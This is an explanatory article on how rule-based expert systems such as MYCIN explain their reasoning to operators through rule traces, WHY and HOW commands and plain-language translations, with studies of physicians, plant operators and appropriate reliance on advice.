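# Explaining rule-based expert systems to their operators: plain-language and graphical reasoning traces, and what studies show about their use

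## Rule-based expert systems and the people who operate them

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that gives advice on a specialised problem by applying if-then rules, supplied by human experts, to the facts of a case. Many studies call these programs knowledge-based systems. Researchers at Stanford University built the best-known early example, MYCIN, in the 1970s. It advised physicians on which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and which drugs to give. Later systems have advised auditors, insolvency professionals and engineers.

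The operator of an expert system is the person who uses its advice at work and is responsible for the outcome, such as a physician, an auditor, a technician or a member of a plant's control-room staff. Because the system reaches its conclusions by chaining rules together, it can show the operator which rules it used. Designers have long assumed that operators benefit from seeing these rules. They benefit if the explanation helps them accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but it might only make them agree with the system more often.

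### Facts, rules and the inference engine

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN developers' book on the project, describes two main parts of a rule-based expert system. The knowledge base stores the program's knowledge of its subject, mostly as rules. The inference engine applies the rules to a case. Most systems also have an interface for entering data and an explanation facility, which answers questions about the system's conclusions and its requests for data.

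In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues divide a system's stored knowledge into static knowledge, which stays the same from one case to the next, and dynamic knowledge, which belongs to a single case. Dynamic knowledge contains the facts the user has entered and the deductions the system has made from them using its rules. An operator can usually correct a wrong entry on the spot, but must wait for whoever maintains the system to fix a wrong rule.

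Each rule has a premise (the "if" part) and an action (the "then" part). Babylonian scribes had catalogued thousands of omens in this if-then form by about 650 BC, including medical ones that linked symptoms to a prognosis. Most rules in an expert system are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which often work but are not guaranteed to. In the MYCIN chapter's example, trying every combination of a safe's three dials is certain to open it, while listening for the tumblers to drop is much faster but sometimes fails. An expert system can therefore apply all its rules correctly and still give bad advice.

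Many systems attach a number to a rule to show how strongly the premise supports the conclusion. In MYCIN this number is called the certainty factor and runs from -1 (strong evidence against) to 1 (strong evidence for). In one MYCIN rule, two laboratory findings, a staining result and a round shape, count as evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism is *Neisseria*.

An inference engine can apply its rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the data, looks for rules whose premises the data satisfy, adds their conclusions to the list of facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, such as "find the cause of the infection", looks for rules that could satisfy that goal, and treats their premises as new goals. When no rule can satisfy a goal, it prompts the user for the missing information. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining.

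### A worked example: the pump

The following example is invented, and far smaller than any working system. A plant has a program that watches over a pump, with three rules:

- **Rule 1:** If flow is low and the valve is open, the pump is underperforming.
- **Rule 2:** If the pump is underperforming and vibration is high, the bearing is worn.
- **Rule 3:** If the bearing is worn, reduce load and call maintenance.

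A technician enters three readings: flow is low, the valve is open, and vibration is high. Running forward, the engine finds that both conditions of Rule 1 hold and records a new fact, that the pump is underperforming. That fact and the vibration reading satisfy Rule 2, whose conclusion satisfies Rule 3. The rule trace, meaning the record of which rules the engine tried, which succeeded or failed, and on what facts, looks like this:

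| Step | Rule tried | Facts it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | Flow is low (entered); valve is open (entered) | Succeeded: the pump is underperforming |
| 2 | Rule 2 | Pump is underperforming (from Rule 1); vibration is high (entered) | Succeeded: the bearing is worn |
| 3 | Rule 3 | Bearing is worn (from Rule 2) | Succeeded: reduce load and call maintenance |

When the engine runs backward, the same rules lead to the same advice, but the technician has a different experience. The engine starts with the question of whether to reduce load. Rule 3 could settle that, but it depends on the state of the bearing. Rule 2 could settle the state of the bearing, but it depends on whether the pump is underperforming, which Rule 1 determines. The engine prompts the technician only after reaching Rule 1, first for whether flow is low, then whether the valve is open, and last whether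 vibration is high. To someone at the panel, a question about a valve has no obvious connection with a bearing, so a backward-chaining system has to be able to explain its questions as well as its conclusions.

The trace should also record rules that fail. If the technician had reported normal vibration, Rule 2 would have failed on its second condition and the system would have given no maintenance advice. If the trace records that failure, the explanation facility can show someone who expected a warning why the system gave none. Scott and colleagues include this question among those an explanation facility should handle, along with how the system reached a decision, how it used a piece of information, and why it did not need some other piece.

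### Who reads the trace

Three groups can use this record. The domain expert, who for the pump might be an engineer with years of experience on rotating machinery, supplies the knowledge. The rule builder, or knowledge engineer, turns that knowledge into rules and maintains them. The operator uses the finished system routinely. In the MYCIN developers' model, knowledge engineers and experts may run the system to test it, but they are not among its routine users.

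People who build the rules want a complete trace, because when a conclusion is wrong they need to find the rule responsible. MYCIN's explanations were first used for this kind of debugging, and the original command simply displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. A builder's trace also has to include rules unrelated to the system's subject. In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in expert systems, Southwick (1991) notes that most of these systems contain rules for internal bookkeeping or efficiency, which appear in the explanation whether or not the reader needs them.

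Domain experts read the trace to check that the rules express what they meant. The pump engineer might object to step 2 because high vibration alone does not single out the bearing. Such corrections are hard for anybody else to make. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reports that people who had not written MYCIN's rules had difficulty modifying them, because the rules left out much of the reasoning behind their design.

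The technician on shift has the narrower and more urgent problem of whether to reduce load now and call someone out. The technician cannot rewrite Rule 2, but can notice that an entry is false (the panel shows the valve open, but it stuck half shut this morning) or decide that the advice does not fit this pump.

Designers sometimes treated these needs as the same. MYCIN's developers credit much of their interest in explanation to a 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at M.I.T., who argued that a program must identify its facts and steps so that an expert can correct them. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter of their book, the developers recall that the need for explanation seemed just as obvious to them for the program's eventual users. But those users could not use an explanation to correct the program, as Gorry expected experts to do.

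### Trace, justification and strategy explanations

A trace explanation reports the rules and facts that led to a conclusion. For the pump, it might read, "The bearing is worn because the pump is underperforming and vibration is high."

A justification explanation gives the cause, evidence or principle that supports a rule, for example, "A worn bearing lets the shaft run off-centre, which shakes the pump and reduces its output." Southwick calls this a deep explanation, and in some later experiments that term refers to text that gives the principles behind a recommendation.

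A strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan: "The system checks for lost output before it asks about vibration, because a pump that delivers its full flow can wait for the next routine inspection."

The first kind takes little work to produce, since the program already has the rules and the record of using them. The other two require knowledge that the rules do not contain. Clancey points out that whoever writes a rule, by choosing the order of its conditions, also chooses the order in which the program pursues its goals, and that the rationale for this choice lies outside the rules. The reason why a premise supports its conclusion also lies outside them. Someone has to write this material separately, so it may have low fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches the reasoning that the system actually carried out. A trace explanation that comes straight from the record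 has high fidelity, but a paragraph about bearings and shafts may be good engineering and still play no part in how the program reached its answer.

Different explanations also expose different mistakes. If the valve has stuck half shut, the trace explanation for step 1 still lists "valve is open" among its facts, and a technician who knows otherwise can reject the whole chain of reasoning. Suppose instead that the entries are correct but the fault is a blocked intake, which starves the pump, cuts the flow and makes a healthy pump shake. The trace then shows no error, because Rule 2 did apply. The justification gives an experienced technician a claim to question, since he or she may recall another cause of the same symptoms, but a newcomer may find it convincing.

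### What explanations are for

MYCIN's developers list five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders need to understand what the system contains in order to maintain it, and users need to understand this in order to use it well. Debugging matters because builders add rules a few at a time. Education matters partly because people who feel that they learn from a system are likely to come back to it.

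Acceptance means convincing potential users and managers that the system's conclusions are reasonable. The developers argue that people who have followed the reasoning on several test cases and found it sensible will be more likely to trust the conclusions on new ones. Persuasion concerns the case at hand. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do, so they must understand why a recommendation is appropriate and, according to the chapter, must sometimes be persuaded that it is.

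All of this is reasonable as long as the recommendation is appropriate. Of the five purposes, only debugging is directly about finding errors, and it is mainly the builder's job. An operator who has learned to trust the system on test cases is badly placed to notice a new case that the rules do not fit. Southwick observed that some explanations leave a user happy with a conclusion without conveying what the user would need to refute it. The review therefore proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables someone to act on the conclusion or refute it.

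Lacave and Díez (2004) write in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that without explanation, users could not reject wrong recommendations and would be reluctant to accept right ones. These claims may both be true, but each needs its own evidence. For *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate a system's output. They found that explanations made the advice more acceptable, and that justification was the most effective type. They expect the same result in other fields where, as in auditing, nobody can readily verify whether a decision was correct, but in those fields it is also hardest to tell whether users should have been persuaded.

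### Adherence and appropriate reliance

Separating the two effects takes more exact terms. Adherence is how far the user's decision follows the system's advice, whether or not the advice is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the four possible outcomes when a person must either follow a recommendation or override it:

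| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Correct adherence | Wrong adherence |
| **The operator overrides it** | Wrong overriding | Correct overriding |

A technician who reduces load every time the pump system recommends it has perfect adherence, but is right only as often as the system is. To improve on the system's accuracy, the technician has to override some of its wrong recommendations. Following wrong recommendations too often is called over-reliance, and overriding correct ones too often is called under-reliance.

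Counting how often people agree with a system does not show whether its advice changed their decisions. A technician may have suspected a faulty bearing before looking at the screen, in which case the advice changed nothing. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed the recent literature on AI advice in general. They excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind, and kept 22 papers from 729 search results. In most of these, participants made their own decision before seeing the advice, which lets researchers see what the advice changed. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions include no such step. Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices, so the review is a weak guide to how professional operators behave.

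Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, whereas reliance means acting on a particular piece of its advice. A technician who distrusts the pump system may still follow its advice when there is no time to check.

Explanations can improve decisions without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that was not rule-based and was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate, but they also made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was correct. When advice is usually right, following it more often tends to improve average accuracy by itself. It would make decisions worse if the system were usually wrong, and even with a good system it doesn't protect people when the advice is wrong.

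## What physicians and plant operators say they need from an explanation

Before anyone had asked the users, people who built medical programs decided that the programs should explain themselves. Gorry's 1973 essay grew out of a program at M.I.T. that gave advice on diagnosing acute kidney failure. The program made good decisions, but it relied on decision analysis, which Gorry thought was useful only after someone had reduced the problem to a small, well-defined choice of action. His group had started work on an AI program for kidney disease, and he listed explanation among the main problems the group would have to solve to make it useful.

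*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* quotes his requirement, which goes beyond identifying steps and facts for an expert to correct. The explanation must be in terms the physician can understand, and the user must be able to find out easily what knowledge the program contains about a particular subject. For example, a physician might want to check whether the program covers kidney stones at all before typing in a patient's data.

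MYCIN's developers extended Gorry's demand to ordinary users, but they did not test whether those users wanted explanations until 1980.

### A survey of physicians

Teach, an educational psychologist, and Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, surveyed two groups of physicians by questionnaire for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981). The first group had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 85 of them (90%) responded. The second was a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, of whom 61 (41%) responded. In total, 146 physicians responded, although the number is given as 200 in another chapter of the MYCIN book. About as many worked in private practice as in academic medicine, and 46% had no experience with computers.

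The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultation system should be able to do, from strongly disagree (-2) to strongly agree (2). These are some of the average ratings:

| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
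| Make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate the way physicians think | 0.64 |
| Never make a mistake in planning treatment | -0.25 |
| Never make a wrong diagnosis | -0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | -0.80 |

The physicians' most important demand was for explanation, and they disagreed less about it than about any other statement. Their demands did not differ significantly by specialty, type of practice or experience with computers. Half of those who took the course answered the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen overall, but the order of importance had not changed.

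The physicians' ratings do not establish Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The physicians rejected the demand that a system should *never* be wrong, which no human consultant could meet either. They did not have to choose between a system that explains itself and a more accurate one that does not. Because respondents can agree with every statement on a questionnaire, they could also agree that a system should explain itself without giving anything up.

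The sample is another reason for caution, since more than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on the subject and nearly all had ties to a university. Teach and Shortliffe warn in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, though they later write that they see no reason to expect a very different result from a national survey.

The questionnaire also had only one statement about explanation, which did not specify what the explanation should contain. A physician who wanted to see the rules and one who wanted the medical reasons behind them would both have agreed with it. Teach and Shortliffe recommend that a system justify its advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms and adapt to what the user already knows. This is sensible, but it is their own judgment, since the ratings do not address either point.

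People can want explanations for opposite reasons. A physician who hopes to catch the system's mistakes would rate explanation highly, and so would one who wants reassurance before signing a prescription. Their ratings cannot show which motive they have, or whether an explanation would help either of them notice a mistake. On average, the physicians surveyed thought it unlikely that consultation systems would lead to "cookbook medicine" and weaken their judgment, though opinions varied widely. They were predicting their own behaviour, and many had never used a computer.

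*Why doctors don't use computers*, a study of practising physicians, residents and medical students, found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital's computer-based information system. A designer who ignores what physicians say they want may therefore build a system that few of them use. Even physicians who use a system often may rely on it too much or too little.

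### What people ask human advisers

Studies of people seeking advice from other people give a better idea of what an explanation should contain, because the questions come up while someone is trying to solve a real problem. Alty and Coombs (1980), summarised by Woods (1985) in *Cognitive Technologies*, studied face-to-face advice to computer users at a university. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for specific information and offered a solution with little indication of how he or she had reached it. The solution usually fixed the immediate problem, but often not the underlying one. For example, a user whose program keeps running out of memory might be told how to get more memory, when the real trouble is that the program loads the same file a hundred times.

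In the more successful sessions, an experienced computer user with a task to complete consulted a specialist in the local system. They shared control of the conversation and worked out together which facts mattered and what the problem really was. Because these users already knew a good deal, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from sharing control rather than from their knowledge.

Woods thinks the unsatisfactory sessions closely resemble sessions with computer consultants that gather data and then issue a solution. A backward-chaining expert system can easily fall into this pattern, because its rules determine what it asks and when. An explanation facility lets the user interrupt and ask why, but the user still has little say in how the problem is defined.

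Pollack, Hirschberg and Webber (1982), in *User Participation in the Reasoning Processes of Expert Systems*, looked at transcripts of a radio talk show in which callers asked an expert for financial advice. They found that these conversations were best understood as negotiations, and argued that an expert system should let its users direct the dialogue and should consider their goals and expectations when interpreting what they say and responding.

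If advice is a negotiation, the person seeking it may already have a plan and want to know why the adviser prefers a different one. A reasoning trace does not answer this, because it covers only the rules that led to the system's own choice. The system would also have to evaluate the user's plan and show which rule or fact counts against it.

Drawing on this research, Woods lists questions a good adviser should be able to answer. They include what would happen if the person took a certain step, what side effects that step would have, how two things interact, what causes a problem and how to prevent it. People also need to know what must be in place before they act and what they will have to deal with afterwards.

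A system with only a simple set of rules cannot answer many of these questions. The pump system described earlier, for example, advises a technician to reduce load because a bearing is worn. If the technician asks, "What if the vibration were normal?", the system can change that fact and run its rules again. But it cannot answer "What if I keep the pump at full load until the morning?", because none of its three rules covers how fast a worn bearing deteriorates or what happens to the rest of the plant when the pump slows down. It would need knowledge of how the pump behaves over time, which it did not need for the diagnosis.

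These studies suggest that people want to know the consequences of acting on advice as well as the reasoning behind it, a need that the physicians' questionnaire could not have revealed. However, the studies covered advice on computing and personal finance, not medicine or plant operation, and people may ask a program different questions from the ones they ask a person.

### Operators in plants and physics experiments

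Control room operators are constantly concerned with the consequences of acting. *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge* (Huuskonen, 1997), a doctoral thesis from the Technical Research Centre of Finland, draws on case studies, interviews and earlier literature. It covers power plants, steel mills, paper factories and the control systems of experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Much of what the operators struggled with was ordinary automation, such as alarms and interlocks (controls that block an action under certain conditions), rather than expert systems. But this automation also applies fixed logical conditions to readings, and operators often wonder why it did what it did.

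Visiting physicists operated one of the experiments at CERN, usually for a week or two at a time and after only brief training. At four one morning, alarm number 15 went off because a plotter had run out of ink. The student on duty silenced the buzzer and read the procedure, which seemed to suggest that the magnet's cooling system could be shut down. That would have been serious for the data collection and perhaps for the machinery. Unsure what to do, the student woke the control expert on call, who drove in and took a few minutes to find the cause.

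Huuskonen mostly blames the design of the alarm system, but also notes that the student would have benefited from better information about the original problem, the alarm system's functions and the right action. Even a trace explanation as simple as "Alarm 15 is on because the plotter is out of ink" would have been enough here, because it identifies the cause and lets any reader see that the matter can wait.

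#### Work at the pace of the process

Plant operators spend long quiet periods on routine monitoring. When something disturbs the process, they have to bring it back under control, often in a hurry, so they have little time to read explanations when they need them most.

Plant operators may also need to know about events from before their shift. Some industrial processes take hours or even days to respond to a change, and a typical shift lasts about eight hours, so the operator who sees an effect may not have been there for its cause. The plant's databases often contain the relevant history, but operators do not always have proper access to it.

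One power plant operator told Huuskonen that there were three ways to deal with an unknown alarm: ignore it, ask other people or, as a last resort, look in the manuals. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that if getting an explanation takes as long as finding the right page of a manual, an operator in a hurry will probably ask a colleague or do nothing. When control logic causes trouble, operators tend to call in the maintenance staff, but they are not available on night shifts.

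#### Hidden dependencies

Operators at one power plant had to live with an alarm that they could not dismiss. It came from the interaction of two fans, one for flue gas and one that cooled the first fan's bearing:

1. An automatic sequence stopped the flue gas fan, and also stopped the bearing fan.
2. Without cooling, the bearing's temperature rose above its safety limit.
3. The protection logic restarted the bearing fan and raised an alarm.
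4. The flue gas fan started again and everything returned to normal, but the alarm stayed on.

To dismiss the alarm, the operators would have had to stop the bearing fan, which was impossible while the flue gas fan was running. They found such design errors very irritating, even though most were harmless. An operator who sees only the alarm message cannot tell this design error from a real fault in the bearing. A trace explanation would show the difference, though someone would still have to fix the logic to get rid of the alarm.

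In other cases, the dependency is in the process itself. In a gas system at CERN, the pressure in the main loop depended largely on a vent valve on the far side of the diagram. The diagram showed the pipe connections, but only the written documentation explained how the valve affected the pressure. If an expert system advised adjusting that valve, a list of the rules it had used might make little sense to an operator who didn't know about this effect.

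Sensors fail too, so operators must keep asking whether the readings are true. After building a prototype that explained control logic, Huuskonen noted that operators want to know what happened in the process, not just which input caused an output. For the pump, a trace explanation can go back as far as "flow is low", but the technician wants to know whether the intake is blocked or the flow sensor has failed.

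Huuskonen sorted the possible questions by their subject and by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. The following examples are adapted from the thesis:

| | About the process | About the automation | About the advice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | Where does this pipe lead? | Do these measurements have alarms? | Which faults are linked to overheating? |
| **How things work** | Why does the flow fall when I start the pump? | What set off this alarm? | How did the system decide that the bearing is faulty? |
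| **Reasons and purposes** | Why are there two pumps side by side? | What is this interlock for? | Why is the system asking me this? |

These questions are illustrations, so we cannot infer from them how often operators ask each kind. But they do show that a trace explanation can answer only some of the questions in the right-hand column and few of the others. Questions about purposes are especially hard to answer because the plant's designers often never recorded the reasons for their choices.

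#### Errors and limits

According to Huuskonen's thesis, industrial users are quick to abandon a support system after its first wrong answer but are much more tolerant of human experts' mistakes. The thesis gives no figures for this. Huuskonen suggests that people may be more forgiving of each other because humans are good at recovering from their errors and finding explanations for them.

If operators do behave this way, a single error could lead them to abandon a system that is right 95% of the time, and they would lose far more good advice than bad. An explanation might prevent this by showing, for instance, that the error came from a faulty reading and not from a bad rule. Huuskonen hopes that operators will come to trust systems that justify their results, but warns that too much trust can be dangerous.

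Operators also need to know which questions a system can handle. Most successful expert systems cover a very limited subject, and people find it hard to tell whether a particular question falls within it. Huuskonen therefore argues that a system should be able to describe its own limits. This is close to Gorry's demand that users be able to find out what knowledge a program contains, and the physicians gave a similar idea their third-highest rating.

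Knowing the system's limits can help an operator reject wrong advice that would look sound in a trace explanation. In the earlier case of the pump with the blocked intake, a notice that the system "checks for bearing wear only, not for blockages" would give the technician a reason to inspect the intake before accepting the diagnosis.

### Time, stakes and knowledge

Physicians and control-room operators need different things from an explanation. A physician can usually decide when to consult a system and how long to spend on it, though Teach and Shortliffe advise designers to avoid adding to the physician's work by having the system replace an existing task where possible. An operator has only as much time as the process allows. But a physician in an emergency may have seconds, and an engineer investigating last night's shutdown may have all day. The same system may therefore need to offer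 a one-line reason during a disturbance and a full history afterwards.

The stakes also differ for physicians and operators. A physician is responsible for a particular patient and may have to defend the treatment to that patient or to a court, so the explanation has to give medical reasons that the physician accepts and can repeat. An operator has to balance production, cost, safety and environmental goals, which can conflict, and Huuskonen notes that operators are seldom told these goals explicitly. If the system advises reducing the load on a pump, the operator needs to know that this protects the bearing but lowers output, because a needless shutdown is also a costly mistake.

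Physicians and operators also differ in what they already know. Physicians are trained in the subject the rules cover and can often judge whether a medical reason is sound. Operators know their plant's daily routines well but may rarely have seen the fault in front of them. General education does not fill this gap. Some operators at CERN had doctorates in physics and were still unsure of themselves with unfamiliar subsystems.

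Operators also see most of the plant through its instruments, and the expert system may get its data from the same ones. A physician who doubts a finding can often examine the patient again, but an operator may not realise there is anything to doubt, so the explanation should show where each fact came from. With the pump's stuck valve, for example, it would help the technician to know that "valve is open" means only that the control system sent the command to open it.

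## How MYCIN turned its rules into plain-language answers

MYCIN's developers built its explanation facility in stages over about four years, starting with the debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP.

### From RULE to WHY

By 1973, Shortliffe had added this command, called RULE. Whenever MYCIN asked a question, it was working on a rule that needed the answer, so RULE also showed what had prompted the question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the developers agreed at their weekly meetings that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a physician, so they wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared that year, RULE was the explanation facility's only function.

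RULE could explain only the current rule, as Shortliffe acknowledges in *Details of the Consultation System*. So a physician might learn that MYCIN was asking about the patient's hospital stay because of a rule about classes of bacteria, but not why the class mattered.

Davis, who had since joined the project, expanded RULE into a command called WHY, which could follow the reasoning all the way up to the program's main goal, and added HOW, which follows it back down. This work became part of TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts inspect and correct MYCIN's rules. Meanwhile, Shortliffe and later Scott worked on letting users type questions in English. The four main developers of these features described them in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977).

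### Translating a rule

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, but its developers wrote them all with only 60 primitives, or basic building blocks. RULE009, the *Neisseria* rule mentioned earlier, uses three of them: $AND joins the conditions, SAME tests whether something has a particular value, and CONCLUDE records a conclusion.

| Part of RULE009 in LISP | What the physician reads |
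|---|---|
| `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` | The gram stain of the organism is gramneg |
| `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)` | The morphology of the organism is coccus |
| `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)` | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the identity of the organism is Neisseria |

CNTXT stands for whatever the program is applying the rule to, such as the first organism from a blood culture. The gram stain is a laboratory dye test that divides bacteria into two groups, and a coccus is a round bacterium. The number 800 is the rule's certainty factor in thousandths.

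The program produces the right-hand column by filling in blanks in fragments of English. The developers stored one fragment with each primitive and each medical attribute. The fragment for an organism's identity, for example, is "the identity of *", and the program replaces the asterisk with the organism's name. It then puts the completed phrase into a blank in a larger fragment, and repeats this until it has a whole clause.

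Most clauses follow the pattern "the [attribute] of [object] is [value]". For a patient with a fever, this would produce "the febrile of patient-1 is yes", so the developers stored a complete phrase for yes-or-no attributes, such as "* is febrile". Shortliffe admits that some translations are still in "somewhat stilted English".

Each primitive also has a template that specifies what its parts mean. The template for CONCLUDE lists an object, an attribute, a value, the certainty of the premise and the rule's certainty factor, in that order. Templates let the program search the rules by content. To find every rule that can identify *Neisseria*, it takes the rules that conclude something about identity and keeps those with *Neisseria* in the value position.

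Scott and colleagues preferred to describe the primitives rather than write an English description for every rule, because there were far fewer primitives and a new rule made from them would need no new description. This method also helps keep explanations faithful to the rules, since the English comes from the same code that the inference engine runs. Changing a rule also changes its explanation, whereas a separately written description could easily go out of date.

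### The history tree

MYCIN keeps its rule trace as a history tree, organised by goal. The entry for each goal lists any question the program asked the user and the rules it tried. If a rule failed, the entry also gives the reason, such as a false clause. When a rule sets up a new goal, the entry for that goal goes one level down.

Scott and colleagues give part of a tree for a patient with an infection:

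- Goal: the identity of Organism-1. Asked question 7. RULE009 failed; RULE003 succeeded.
  - Goal: the gram stain of Organism-1. Asked question 11. No rules to try.
  - Goal: the category of Organism-1. RULE037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the infection is hospital-acquired. Asked question 15. No rules to try.

Their diagram shows clause 1 of RULE009 as the one that failed, which seems to be a mistake. In the matching dialogue, the organism is gram-negative, which satisfies clause 1, and rod-shaped, which makes clause 2 false.

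### Moving up with WHY and down with HOW

In question 15, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. A physician who doesn't see the relevance can type WHY. The program first restates the question in full, so that the physician can check how it has interpreted "why". It then presents RULE037 in a rearranged form:

1. The answer will help to determine the category of Organism-1.
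2. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen).
3. If the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
4. There would also be "weakly suggestive evidence (.1)" that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

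The stored rule only lists four conditions and two conclusions. The program shows the physician what depends on the answer by separating the conditions it has already established from the one that is still open.

If the physician types WHY again, the program moves up one level in the history tree and explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and that RULE003 connects the two. Repeating the command eventually leads to the top of the tree. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session about a real patient, in which the user asked why it mattered whether the patient had burns. The program answered that burns would be evidence for *Pseudomonas*. After one more WHY, the user reached the rule for choosing a treatment, which governs the whole consultation.

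HOW works in the opposite direction. MYCIN numbers each clause in an answer, and the physician can ask how the program established that clause. MYCIN supports the claim that the organism is facultative by citing RULE027, which gave that claim a certainty of 0.8 and another possibility 0.2. When asked how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it replies, "You said so [question 11]."

A physician who then realised that the entry was wrong could type CHANGE 11 to correct it. However, the instructions advised against this because the program had to redo its analysis of the patient from the beginning, which could be slow.

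The user can also ask HOW about a goal the program hasn't reached yet. The program then lists the rules it has used so far, the one it is using now and those it may try later. It leaves out any that the facts of the case already exclude, so that the user doesn't pursue reasoning that can't succeed.

#### Accuracy and level of detail

*Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, ranks accuracy as the most important design goal, followed by comprehensibility and then ease of use. To help with debugging, Davis resisted the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" by hiding the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour.

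This accuracy sometimes made the explanations harder to understand or less helpful. The first eight or nine questions in a consultation came from start-up routines, not from the usual chain of rules, and a user who asked WHY about them could be shown operations that made little sense to a non-programmer. Some other questions got a special reply. When the user in the 1978 session asked why the patient's race mattered, MYCIN replied that race was one of five standard facts about a patient and might be useful later. This was accurate but gave a physician little help in deciding how carefully to answer.

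Davis also gave users some control over the level of detail. TEIRESIAS measures the information in a rule as −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A rule that is true by definition has a CF of 1, so it contains no information. A rule with a CF of 0.5 contains between six and seven times as much as one with a CF of 0.9. The program adds up these amounts along the chain from the current question to the main goal and scales the total to 10. "WHY 4" then covers about four-tenths of the chain in one answer. In the chapter's example, this compresses three steps into a single sentence. If the result is too cryptic, the user can type EXPLAIN to see the missing steps.

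The chapter concedes that this measure has no formal justification. The measure also counts two rules with the same certainty factor as equally informative, even if the physician already knows one of them. Wallis and Shortliffe later worked on adapting explanations to the user's level of expertise.

The approach assumes that replaying a program's steps, at the right level of detail, explains its behaviour. Davis had reason to expect this to work for MYCIN because its rules came from medical experts trying to set out their own reasoning, and because people routinely reason from conditions to conclusions. But according to the chapter, nobody had yet tried to prove formally that the program's approach was intuitive enough for a replay to explain it.

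### Why the system did not reach a conclusion

A physician may be more interested in a conclusion that MYCIN failed to reach, and can ask, for example, why it ruled out *Streptococcus* when the physician expected it. The program finds every rule that could have led to that conclusion and checks what happened to each one. In Scott and colleagues' example, the only such rule was RULE033. MYCIN never tried it because its second clause requires a round organism, and the program had already established that the organism wasn't round. The physician can then ask why it isn't round, and learns that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

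MYCIN stops checking a rule at the first false clause, so its answer about why a rule failed may mention only one of several false clauses. A physician who shows that this clause is wrong cannot assume that the rule would have succeeded without it.

The TEIRESIAS chapter shows how failed rules can expose a fault. Davis had deliberately removed a rule, and MYCIN then named both *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of a patient's infection. An expert reviewing the case objected to *Pseudomonas*:

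1. The explanation showed that this conclusion depended partly on the organism's category being unknown.
2. The expert used HOW to ask why the category was unknown, and learned that two rules that could have determined it had failed.
3. One of them applied only to infections acquired in hospital, and the other required, among other things, a very young patient with meningitis. Neither fitted this patient, a 34-year-old who had not caught the infection in hospital.
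4. The expert concluded that the program should have been able to work out the category, and started to add a new rule.

This case demonstrates well how to trace an error to its source. But the expert already knew that *Pseudomonas* was wrong, so we cannot tell from it whether the explanation would have alerted a physician who did not know.

Outside debugging sessions, HOW left out the failed rules because they were not normally useful to "the average observer", according to *Explanation*. But an operator who suspects that the system has missed something needs this information. Physicians using MYCIN could still get it, but only if they thought to ask a "why not" question.

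### Questions in typed English

Users could follow MYCIN's current line of reasoning with the single-word commands WHY and HOW. For other questions, MYCIN had a general question answerer, which they could use during a consultation or after the program gave its advice. It answered questions about a particular case ("How did you use the aerobicity of Organism-1?") and about the program's medical knowledge ("Is blood a sterile site?").

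Shortliffe did not attempt to solve the general problem of understanding English. On the advice of Colby, a researcher then at Stanford, he relied on keywords and on the limited vocabulary of infectious diseases. If a physician asks, "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?", the program takes these steps:

1. It replaces words with standard synonyms from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, so "decide" becomes "conclude".
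2. It compares the question with about 50 patterns. The words "when do you conclude" identify it as a request for rules, and the rest of the question describes what those rules must conclude.
3. It scores the medical attributes that the words might refer to. Whether an organism is a contaminant gets the highest score.
4. It retrieves the ten rules that reach a conclusion on this point, lists their numbers and asks which ones the physician wants to see.

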